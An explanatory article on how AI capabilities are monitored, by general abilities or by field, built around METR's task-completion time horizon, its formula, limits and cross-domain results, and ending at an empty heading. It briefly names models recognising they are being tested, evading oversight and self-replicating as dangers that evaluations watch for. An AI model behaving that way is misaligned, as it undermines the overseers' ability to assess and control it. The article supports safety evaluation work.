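# Monitoring AI by General Capabilities or by Subject Area

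## What can be monitored and how task length is measured

Monitoring AI capabilities means measuring what AI systems can do, repeatedly and in the same way, so that people notice a dangerous change before it does harm. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups do this. Many of the companies that build the most advanced models have committed to using such measurements when deciding which safeguards a model needs. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly for this purpose. Most indicators come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

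People who monitor AI can't measure everything, so they have to choose what to track. They can track subject areas, which are fields of knowledge or work such as biology, cybersecurity or software (often called "domains" in the technical literature). Or they can track cross-cutting capabilities, which are abilities that help in many subject areas, such as finishing long tasks or using tools. The table below pairs three subject areas with four cross-cutting capabilities and gives a possible test task for each pairing.

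| | Long tasks | Tool use | Learning from feedback | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Plan a month of experiments and analyse the results | Search a gene database and interpret what comes back | Revise a laboratory protocol after a failed run | Notice that a question about a virus belongs to a safety test |
| **Cybersecurity** | Find two inputs for which a modified hashing algorithm gives the same output | Work out what a compiled program does by taking it apart | Change approach after a practice server rejects the first attempt | Tell a practice target from a real company's system |
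| **Software** | Make a trading simulator run 30 times as fast | Convert a data file with a short Python script | Read an error message and correct the code | Recognise that a job needs access the model does not have |

The four entries under long tasks and tool use for cybersecurity and software describe work given to models by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The other eight entries are illustrations.

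Each test fills one cell. The hashing task gives information about long tasks in cybersecurity, but a perfect score on it would not show how the same model handles a month of laboratory planning or whether it can tell that someone is testing it. To make a general statement, a monitor has to combine cells. Combining the cells in a row gives a judgement about a subject area ("this model is strong in cybersecurity"), and combining those in a column gives a judgement about a capability ("this model can finish long tasks"). Both methods use the same cells, so a gain in scores would show up in both, but at different sizes. Suppose each cell held a score out of 100. A gain of 20 points on long tasks in all three subject areas would raise that column's average by 20 and each row's average by only 5. A gain of 20 points in every cybersecurity cell would raise the cybersecurity row's average by 20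 and each column's average by about 7.

Real tests can fit more than one category in the table. A model working on the hashing problem also needs to use tools and learn from its failed attempts, so placing the task under "long tasks" is a judgement about what mostly determines success.

The four capabilities need firmer definitions, because each has a loose everyday sense:

- **Long-task completion** is the ability to carry a piece of work through many steps that depend on one another. The trading simulator is an example: a skilled programmer needs about eight hours to rewrite it for a graphics processor without breaking any of its functions.
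- **Tool use** is the ability to operate software outside the model itself. A language model on its own only produces text. METR's tests surround it with a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, and the model can then inspect some example files and write a script that converts data from one format to another.
- **Learning from feedback** is the ability to change course in the light of what the last action produced. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, sorted failed attempts by cause. In 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model had kept repeating an action that did not work. The same fault accounted for 2 of 32 failures by OpenAI's later model o1.
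- **Situational awareness** is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing it. A model that knows it makes slips in mental arithmetic, and so hands a calculation to Python, shows a modest form of it.

### The time horizon

The long-tasks column has the best-developed measure of the four. METR introduced this measure, the task-completion time horizon, in a March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

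The paper was meant to fix a practical problem with benchmarks, known as saturation. Within a few years of a benchmark's release, the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. As a result, there was no single scale for both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a passage of text, and the models of 2025. Human working time provided one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes it as a common currency for very different kinds of task. The researchers Richard Ngo and Ajeya Cotra had both earlier proposed describing AI systems by the length of task they can handle.

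METR also had reason to expect task length to matter, because AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) seemed to fail at stringing actions together more often than they lacked the skill for any single step. METR's announcement post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports that models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours.

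The measurement starts with a collection of tasks, originally 170. Sixty-six were single steps of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, took from one minute to around 30 hours. The remaining seven, from a benchmark called RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems, each designed to take an expert eight hours. The parts of a long task must depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

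METR then timed people. These human baselines include more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, most of them by professionals with about five years' experience in the relevant field. On the longer tasks, METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while an ordinary average would be 75. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, said METR used the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt and relied on its researchers' estimates.

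METR timed people who already had the expertise each task required. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a few minutes for someone who knows how, although far fewer people know how to do the second. A scale based on working time puts the two close together. Rein accepted this as part of the design. Models could already answer exam questions that most people can't, but they struggled with errands. METR therefore wanted to set expertise aside and get closer to something like the number of actions a job requires, which belongs to a column of the table.

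METR then gave each model about eight attempts at each task, with the same tools the human testers had, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at a human level of performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

One model's results can be plotted as points, with human time on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical axis. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for outcomes that either happen or do not (METR, 2026). For each model separately, METR chooses the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that a dozen near-copies do not determine the result. The 50% horizon is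 the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date, and the points lay close to an exponential trend. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The plot shows both the level, which is the length of the horizon at a given date, and the doubling time, which is how long the best models take to double it. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon, because a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon together but leaves the rate of growth much the same.

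### The formula and a worked example

In symbols, with h for the model's 50% horizon and t for the time a task takes people, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings needed to get from the task's length to the horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the probability is one half for any β.

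Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. Both values are realistic. The paper put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025, at 59 minutes, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite.

A 15-minute task is two doublings short of the 60-minute horizon. Multiplying 2 by 0.6 gives 1.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the model should succeed about 77% of the time. A 4-hour task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so 1.2 becomes −1.2 and the success rate falls to about 23%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P equals 0.8. This requires β(log₂ h − log₂ t) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, and halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives about 12 minutes.

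A model with a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate would have a horizon of only 12 minutes at an 80% success rate. Measurements show the same gap, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at around 15 minutes. Across models, the revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

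The slope decides how wide that gap is. With β = 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If β were 1.2, the same one-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which turns a slope of 0.6 into about 0.87 for the same curve.)

Extending the same arithmetic gives this model a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but METR does not report such figures. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

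The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. That is open to question because Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

METR still uses this method, but in January 2026 it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It now runs each task six times. Even the larger suite is now nearly too easy for models, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current figures, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's newest estimates are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

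### Two misreadings

The hours in a two-hour horizon are human hours and measure how difficult a task is, though people often take them to mean how long the AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write working code in one go. A model's horizon would not change if it finished a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, or if it ran all night on a task it never solved.

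A two-hour horizon applies to the kind of task in the suite, though it can also be misread as covering all work that takes a person two hours. Horizons on other kinds of task can be very different. The note for METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, when the best models had horizons of hours on software.

Even within software, the people being timed are new to the project and work from written instructions, much like a freelance contractor on the first day. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters on a few repairs to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor two hours may take an insider a few minutes.

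A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't tell from the horizon alone which group a particular two-hour job falls into.

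### Why the first tasks were about software

The original tasks came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with some general reasoning. In the AXRP interview, Rein gave three reasons for choosing these fields. The dangers that most concern METR involve them, since an AI that could automate AI research or break into computer systems might cause a catastrophe. AI companies were also putting much of their effort into these fields. Finally, a program can automatically check whether code works, but it can't reliably judge whether a short story is good.

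Rein conceded that the second reason also counts against measuring the horizon on programming. If companies train their models hardest on programming, the result will overstate the models' abilities in other fields. Rein countered that the training methods might be general, in which case models would make similar gains in other fields once companies turned to them. The original suite could not settle this, because almost all of its long tasks were in the software and cybersecurity cells of one column, and the biology cell was empty.

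The paper's later title reflects this limit. The March 2025 version had "long tasks" in its title, while the version Kwa and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had "long software tasks". They also caution in the revised text that a time horizon always depends on the subject area, the mix of tasks and the skill of the people timed. By then METR had begun to cover other subject areas, applying the method in July 2025 to nine published benchmarks in fields from mathematics to driving. It left two well-known tests of dangerous capabilities, CVE-Bench in cybersecurity and ProtocolQA in biology, for future work, listing them among the benchmarks that still lacked human completion times.

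## The arguments for each way of monitoring

METR began with software and left other fields for later. That order makes sense only if progress in one field gives some information about progress in others, and people who monitor AI disagree about how much. Few of them favor only general or only subject-specific monitoring. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's co-founder Beth Barnes explained why METR prefers broad tests of autonomy, but also said it designs its tests by working backwards from specific threats. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six "tripwires", which are capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. Five belong to particular fields, and the sixth is AI research, which Karnofsky included partly because it might indicate general problem-solving ability.

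### The case for cross-cutting capabilities

One argument for tracking general abilities is that a single advance in AI improves performance in many fields at once. Benchmark scores are consistent with this, since a better model usually scores higher in science, programming and mathematics together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this index predicts a model's scores on the individual benchmarks very well. The post also describes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. That sum explained about half of the variation.

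Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found a similar pattern on a public leaderboard in July 2026. Zhu used twelve benchmarks, and 96 entries, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all of them. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from an average of the other eleven benchmarks, which accounted for 77% of the variation in those scores.

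Scores have moved together, but a monitor who relies on a general measure must also assume that the scores share a cause and that the same cause drives dangerous skills outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's post describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, companies have to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and companies pay to develop them all. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early large language models seemed to fit the deep world, because training them to predict web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. The post finds a little evidence that current models are contingent, because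 Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at agentic coding without being exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Newer models are better at most things, so two benchmarks can look related simply because the sample mixes old and new models. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. Zhu cites earlier analyses that found one, three and eight, and the *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicts to sets of tests that are not diverse enough. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats the result as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same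 thing. If they do, the correlation between them gives little reason to expect that a skill such as growing viruses will improve along with the others.

Lists of subject areas also leave out any danger that no one has thought of, and more testing can't fix that. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, make this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and spots a biological threat that human experts have missed. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists the assumptions that must hold before tests can justify confidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. One is that the testers have considered every relevant route to harm. This assumption is especially hard to defend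 for AI systems acting on their own, because they may notice routes that people do not.

There is some evidence for this worry. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after developers release a system. A list can also omit well-known dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the initial list from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which covered biological threats and offensive cybersecurity but left out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI systems that do AI research.

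A general measure could cover some of this gap, because an agent that can plan and finish longer projects can probably finish longer harmful ones too. Karnofsky suggests possible tripwires for planning, coordination and evasion of oversight, since AI systems with these abilities could create risks that are hard to predict. But monitors couldn't tell from a rising general score which danger to guard against. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. This applies to general tests too, so a poor result on long tasks would not rule out an unlisted danger. Monitors who prefer subject areas can lengthen the list, and Karnofsky recommends a formal exercise to catalogue all plausible threats. Because a complete catalogue would be hard to produce, the argument supports using a general measure alongside the list, but not in place of it.

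The argument closest to METR's own work starts from Kwa and colleagues' observation that agents have trouble stringing actions together. If the same weakness holds agents back in every field, a monitor who measures it in one field learns something about all of them. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair a mistake. It will finish a 69-step job about half the time, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, it will finish a 138-step job about half the time. A test of single steps would barely show the change, yet the agent can now do jobs twice as long in any field where its error rate has halved. Barnes described a more realistic version in which agents can recover, and their success depends on whether they make errors faster than they fix them.

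*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by a writer with experience at METR, offers other explanations. Long tasks may require taste, such as the taste to design code that others can maintain. They may also require specialised know-how that is hard to find online, or good management of time and computing power. Taste and know-how could differ greatly between fields. If they do, a model might fail a long biology task because it lacks biology skill, not because it lacks persistence. The writer doubts that missing expertise explains failures on METR's tasks, because models know those fields well, but thinks it may matter for large projects in general.

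The post also raises two problems for the simple arithmetic. Agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on, and models have different time horizons in different fields, which a single error rate can't explain. A weaker form of the argument is consistent with the different horizons. An agent that makes ten times as many errors per step in one field will have a horizon about a tenth as long there, but if its error rate halves in both fields over the same period, both horizons will double.

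Finally, general tests require fewer resources. A good test of a dangerous field needs expertise both in the field and in getting the best out of a model, and few people have both. Laboratory work and studies of persuasion also require real experiments, often with new volunteers each time. Barnes said METR concentrated on autonomy and AI research partly because this "gets more things with one thing". Another reason was that an agent that could acquire money and run many copies of itself could put far more effort into designing a weapon than any tester had put into checking whether it could, so earlier reassuring results in that field would lose their value.

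Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in technology mines*, proposed a systematic way to reduce the number of things to monitor. Experts name milestones in AI progress and map which depend on which others, and monitors watch the few that underpin several more. Karnofsky similarly dropped some candidate tripwires because another could give early warning of them. For instance, AI research stands in for research in fields such as robotics and surveillance, since AI companies have strong reasons to improve AI's ability to do it first and its experiments give quick results.

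A general test saves effort only if its results predict results in the fields that nobody tests. Barnes called for research on whether tests designed for one threat give different results from tests designed for another, or all mostly measure a basic ability to keep going. She also thought that other organisations with the right experts should test the specialised fields that METR did not.

### The case for subject areas

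Monitoring by subject area starts from the particular fields where harm happens. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends that an evaluator first identify the decision the test will inform, then the threat, then the capabilities a model would need to carry out that threat, and finally the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. In its running example, the decision is whether to release an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. A general score would be a poor guide, because the decision depends on what one group of people could do to one kind of target with the system's help.

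Karnofsky's tripwires follow similar logic. Each had to involve a plausible threat that could do very great damage, such as a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. Two of the six concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns persuasion. Barnes would accept that harm occurs in particular fields, but she thinks general abilities usually help cause it. In her AXRP interview, she said most of the worst scenarios require either extreme skill in something narrow or an ability to gather resources and carry out a plan over time. For example, copies of a model that couldn't communicate with each other would need extraordinary powers of persuasion to run a coordinated campaign.

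A second reason to look at fields separately is that specialist or hands-on knowledge can be the bottleneck. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. AI may add some rungs, such as information and computer code, while others, such as laboratory materials, remain missing. In one study it cites, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A monitor who looked only at the written protocols would have overestimated what the participants could do in the laboratory.

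The same model can be much more useful to people who already have a laboratory. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 produced working viruses. The project needed experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. So a physical bottleneck may hold back a novice while general progress in AI still helps a well-equipped team achieve more. The null result from the laboratory trial is also limited to models that are now more than a year old.

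Safeguards and laws also often target specific fields. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening, for instance by controlling access to models with strong hacking skills or by screening customers and orders at companies that make DNA. A DNA supplier can't do much in response to a five-point rise in a general index. But some of the most demanding safeguards protect against many dangers at once. Karnofsky's examples include making models reliably refuse harmful requests and protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities in every field, so a general measure could sensibly trigger better security. Existing safety frameworks use both general and field-specific triggers.

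The strongest reason to test fields directly may be that a general score and a dangerous skill can diverge. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, placed models on a single scale of capability that predicted benchmark scores well, but it also found that some models specialised. One model can beat another at coding and lose to it at understanding images. Epoch AI's analysis found a second, much smaller pattern in the scores, which combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness". A general score would have understated the coding skill of models with this profile and overstated their skill at mathematics.

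A dangerous skill can also improve while the model stays the same, and an index based on the model's earlier scores would not reflect the improvement. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Researchers then gave it a better scaffold in a project called Naptime, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

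Defenders of general measures can answer that such exceptions are small compared with the common trend. The Claudiness pattern was only borderline significant, and when Zhu replaced the single average with three factors, the share of variation predicted rose only from 77% to 81%. That gain came with the linear prediction methods, which fitted best; with methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the single average. But a monitor needs to catch the exceptions, so good average accuracy is of limited use. Predictions from Zhu's single average typically missed a withheld score by about half a standard deviation. The twelve benchmarks covered subjects such as academic knowledge, coding and instruction following, and none was a dedicated test of weapons skills.

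### Levels, growth and jumps

Much of this disagreement turns on whether fields differ in how far AI has got, in how fast it is advancing, or in both. A simple model separates the two:

log₂ h_d(t) = a_d + t / T_d

Here h_d(t) is the time horizon in subject area d after t months, T_d is that area's doubling time in months, and a_d is its starting level in doublings. If horizons are in hours, an area with a_d = 3 starts at 2³, or 8 hours. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, each area is a straight line whose starting height depends on a_d and whose steepness depends on T_d.

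Suppose first that every area has the same doubling time, T. The lines are parallel, and a monitor needs only one general measure of growth plus one reading of the level in each area. If one area's horizon is r times shorter than another's, it is log₂ r doublings behind. Each doubling takes T months, so:

lag = T × log₂ r

With r = 10 and T = 6 months, the lag is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doubling times, or about 20 months. If AI can handle 10-hour tasks in software and 1-hour tasks in biology today, it will handle 10-hour biology tasks in about 20 months, when its software horizon will be 100 hours. Misjudging the biology horizon by a factor of two shifts the forecast date by only one doubling time, or six months.

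If doubling times differ, the gap between areas changes continually. If two areas both start with a horizon of one hour and have doubling times of 4 and 20 months, after a year the faster area's horizon has grown 8-fold and the slower one's about 1.5-fold. The ratio between them doubles every five months. A general measure that averaged the two growth rates would show a doubling time of 6.7 months and predict about 3.5-fold growth for each, which is too low for the faster area and too high for the slower one by a factor of 2.3. The size of a lag would also be misleading. An area that is ten times behind and doubles every 20 months needs about 66 months to reach the leader's present level. If it doubles every 4 months and the leader every 20, it takes the lead in about 17 months. Monitors would then have to measure growth separately in each area that matters.

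The remaining case is a sudden jump in one area. Barnett and Thiergart warn that dangerous abilities may not predictably follow milder ones, and that a breakthrough, or merely a better way of drawing out a model's skills, could raise both the milder and the dangerous abilities at once. Suppose a monitor tracks ten areas, all with doubling times of six months, and one area's horizon suddenly grows 8-fold. That area has gained three doublings, or 18 months of normal progress. The average across all ten has gained only 0.3 doublings, or less than two months of progress, which a monitor could easily mistake for noise. Only a recent test in the affected area would show the jump clearly, and the monitor would have one only if that area was on its list.

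The table shows two areas in each case. In the last row, both areas double every six months and one jumps 8-fold during the first year.

| | Horizons now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth, different levels | 10 hours and 1 hour | 40 hours and 4 hours | 160 hours and 16 hours |
| Different growth, equal levels | 1 hour and 1 hour | 8 hours and 1.5 hours | 64 hours and 2.3 hours |
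| Equal growth, one jump | 1 hour and 1 hour | 32 hours and 4 hours | 128 hours and 16 hours |

### Evidence that would separate the cases

A single comparison between fields can't distinguish the cases, because a tenfold gap today is compatible with all of them. Monitors need horizons for several generations of models in each field, based on comparable human timings. If each horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and a monitor compares only the first and last models, it takes about 20 months to distinguish doubling times of 4 and 20 months with confidence, and about 14 years to distinguish 6 months from 7. Measuring more models in between would shorten both waits. The difference between 6 and 7 months also matters less, because it widens the gap between two fields by only about 22% a year.

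A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first. After a jump, later models should stay a constant distance above the old trend line, but after an acceleration the gap should keep growing. Retesting an older model with the new scaffold and a larger token budget would show how much of the change came from the model itself, and this check is needed because of the Naptime result.

Even if scores in every field rose at the same rate for several years, the cause would be uncertain. One general ability could be driving all of them, or companies could be investing in every field at similar rates. In the second case, the scores could diverge as soon as spending shifted. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task their developers did not train them for and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they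 can't easily tell which tests would qualify.

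## Growth rates across nine published benchmarks

In a July 2025 study of nine benchmarks, METR examined whether the growth it had measured in software also appeared in other fields. It ran almost no new tests and estimated each model's time horizon from published scores. A benchmark qualified if METR could estimate how long its tasks take people and many of the best models had public scores on it. On its page of current measurements, METR summarises the result as similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. That would be the equal-growth case from the previous section, which most favours a single general measure.

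### The early argument about levels

Soon after METR's first paper, Epoch AI argued that horizons differ by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task. One of its examples was a similar analysis of chess by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated horizons of hours or days for programs of the early 1990s and decades for modern ones. Besiroglu had to guess how chess ratings translate into human thinking time, and nobody knows how well people would play with years to choose a move. Even so, chess would have been a very misleading measure of AI's general capabilities in 1992.

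OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. People complete about 73% of its tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI system at the time completed 42.5%, even though the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks.

Epoch AI didn't dispute the growth METR had found on software benchmarks, and it thought the seven-month doubling time mattered more than the one-hour horizon. Epoch AI's argument was about how long the horizons were, so the question of how fast they were growing in other fields remained open.

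### Estimating a horizon from published scores

METR's original method uses the result of every attempt at every task. Most public benchmarks report much less, often one percentage per model. METR therefore kept the logistic curve from its earlier work, with h for the horizon, t for the human time and β for the slope, and fitted it in different ways depending on the data available. It also added an allowance for guessing, c:

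P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The value of c is 1/4 for multiple-choice questions with four options and zero for questions with free answers. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is 1/1000. On four-option questions whose length equals its horizon, a model should know the answer half the time and guess correctly on a quarter of the rest, for a score of 62.5%.

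Some benchmarks publish separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks. For these, METR could fit both h and β by maximum likelihood, the same principle as in its original method. Suppose a model solves 80% of 8-minute problems and 30% of 40-minute problems, none of them by guessing. The curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.96 and crosses 50% at about 22 minutes. With more than two groups, a single curve usually can't pass through every point, so maximum likelihood picks the curve that makes the observed scores most probable.

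One overall score isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, β. In that case METR assumed that β was 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve would predict the model's actual score. An error in β changes the estimated horizon little when a model scores near the middle of the range, but a lot when it scores near the top. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 1-minute, 4-minute and 16-minute tasks, a score of 40% implies a horizon of 2.2 minutes if β is 0.6 and 2.6 minutes if β is 1.2. A score of 95% implies 190 minutes if β is 0.6 but only 47 minutes if β is 1.2.

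This error occurred when METR tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut made OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini look much further ahead of earlier models than it was. On METR's own suite, where 0.6 is about right, the shortcut's results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. Below that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, so the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. For the remaining benchmarks, METR fitted a trend line made of straight segments to the horizons of only those models that had set a new record.

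### Where the human times came from

The human times are much rougher than those for METR's own suite. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR averaged the times two experts had recorded for each question. For MATH, a collection of contest problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, METR used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, which is roughly how long similar problems took Kwa when he was preparing for job interviews.

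METR estimated how long each AIME question takes, because no one had timed the questions individually. The contest has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives about 5 minutes for the first and 24 for the last. METR then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant would get the question right, because a question that most people get wrong takes many attempts for each success. It put that chance at 10% for the last question, which raised the estimate from 24 minutes to about four hours.

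METR made the same adjustment for MATH and OSWorld but not for its own suite, where many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models. It acknowledged that this difference may make software horizons look short by comparison. The adjustment also means that a contest question can count as long because few people can solve it, an effect METR had tried to keep out of the original measure.

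The benchmarks also differed in whose working time they used. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, METR used OpenAI's estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. METR's own suite uses the times of newcomers, who can take several times as long. This difference alone could therefore explain why results on two of these benchmarks differ by a factor of a few.

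METR needed a separate method for driving. It took the average distance that Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, covered before the human driver had to take over, using data from a volunteer tracking site. It converted that distance to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is exp(−t/k). That chance is one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that needs help every 100 minutes on average would have a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

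### The results

The table gives the levels METR found in the first half of 2025, which the best models have long since passed. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over one year.

| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| Science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming | GPQA Diamond, MATH, AIME, LiveCodeBench | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (AIME about 3) | 4-fold to 64-fold |
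| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter than the fields above | Similar to the fields above | Similar to the fields above |
| Driving | Tesla FSD | No headline figure | About 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) | 1.5-fold |
| Video understanding | Video-MME | Not usable | Not usable | Not usable |

METR's figures vary a little within the post. The range for science, mathematics and software starts at 50 minutes in the summary and at 30 in the conclusion. The gap for computer use is 40 to 100 times in one place, about 50 times in another and about 100 times in a third.

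METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. The lag formula from the previous section gives the same answer, because a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at 4 months each. A 100-fold gap would mean a lag of 27 months.

The cause of the gap was less clear. The OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures by early agents. The agents often had a sensible plan but missed the button. But METR pointed out that clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, which tests agents on copies of everyday websites and lets them read the page as structured text.

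### Why video length and job prices didn't work

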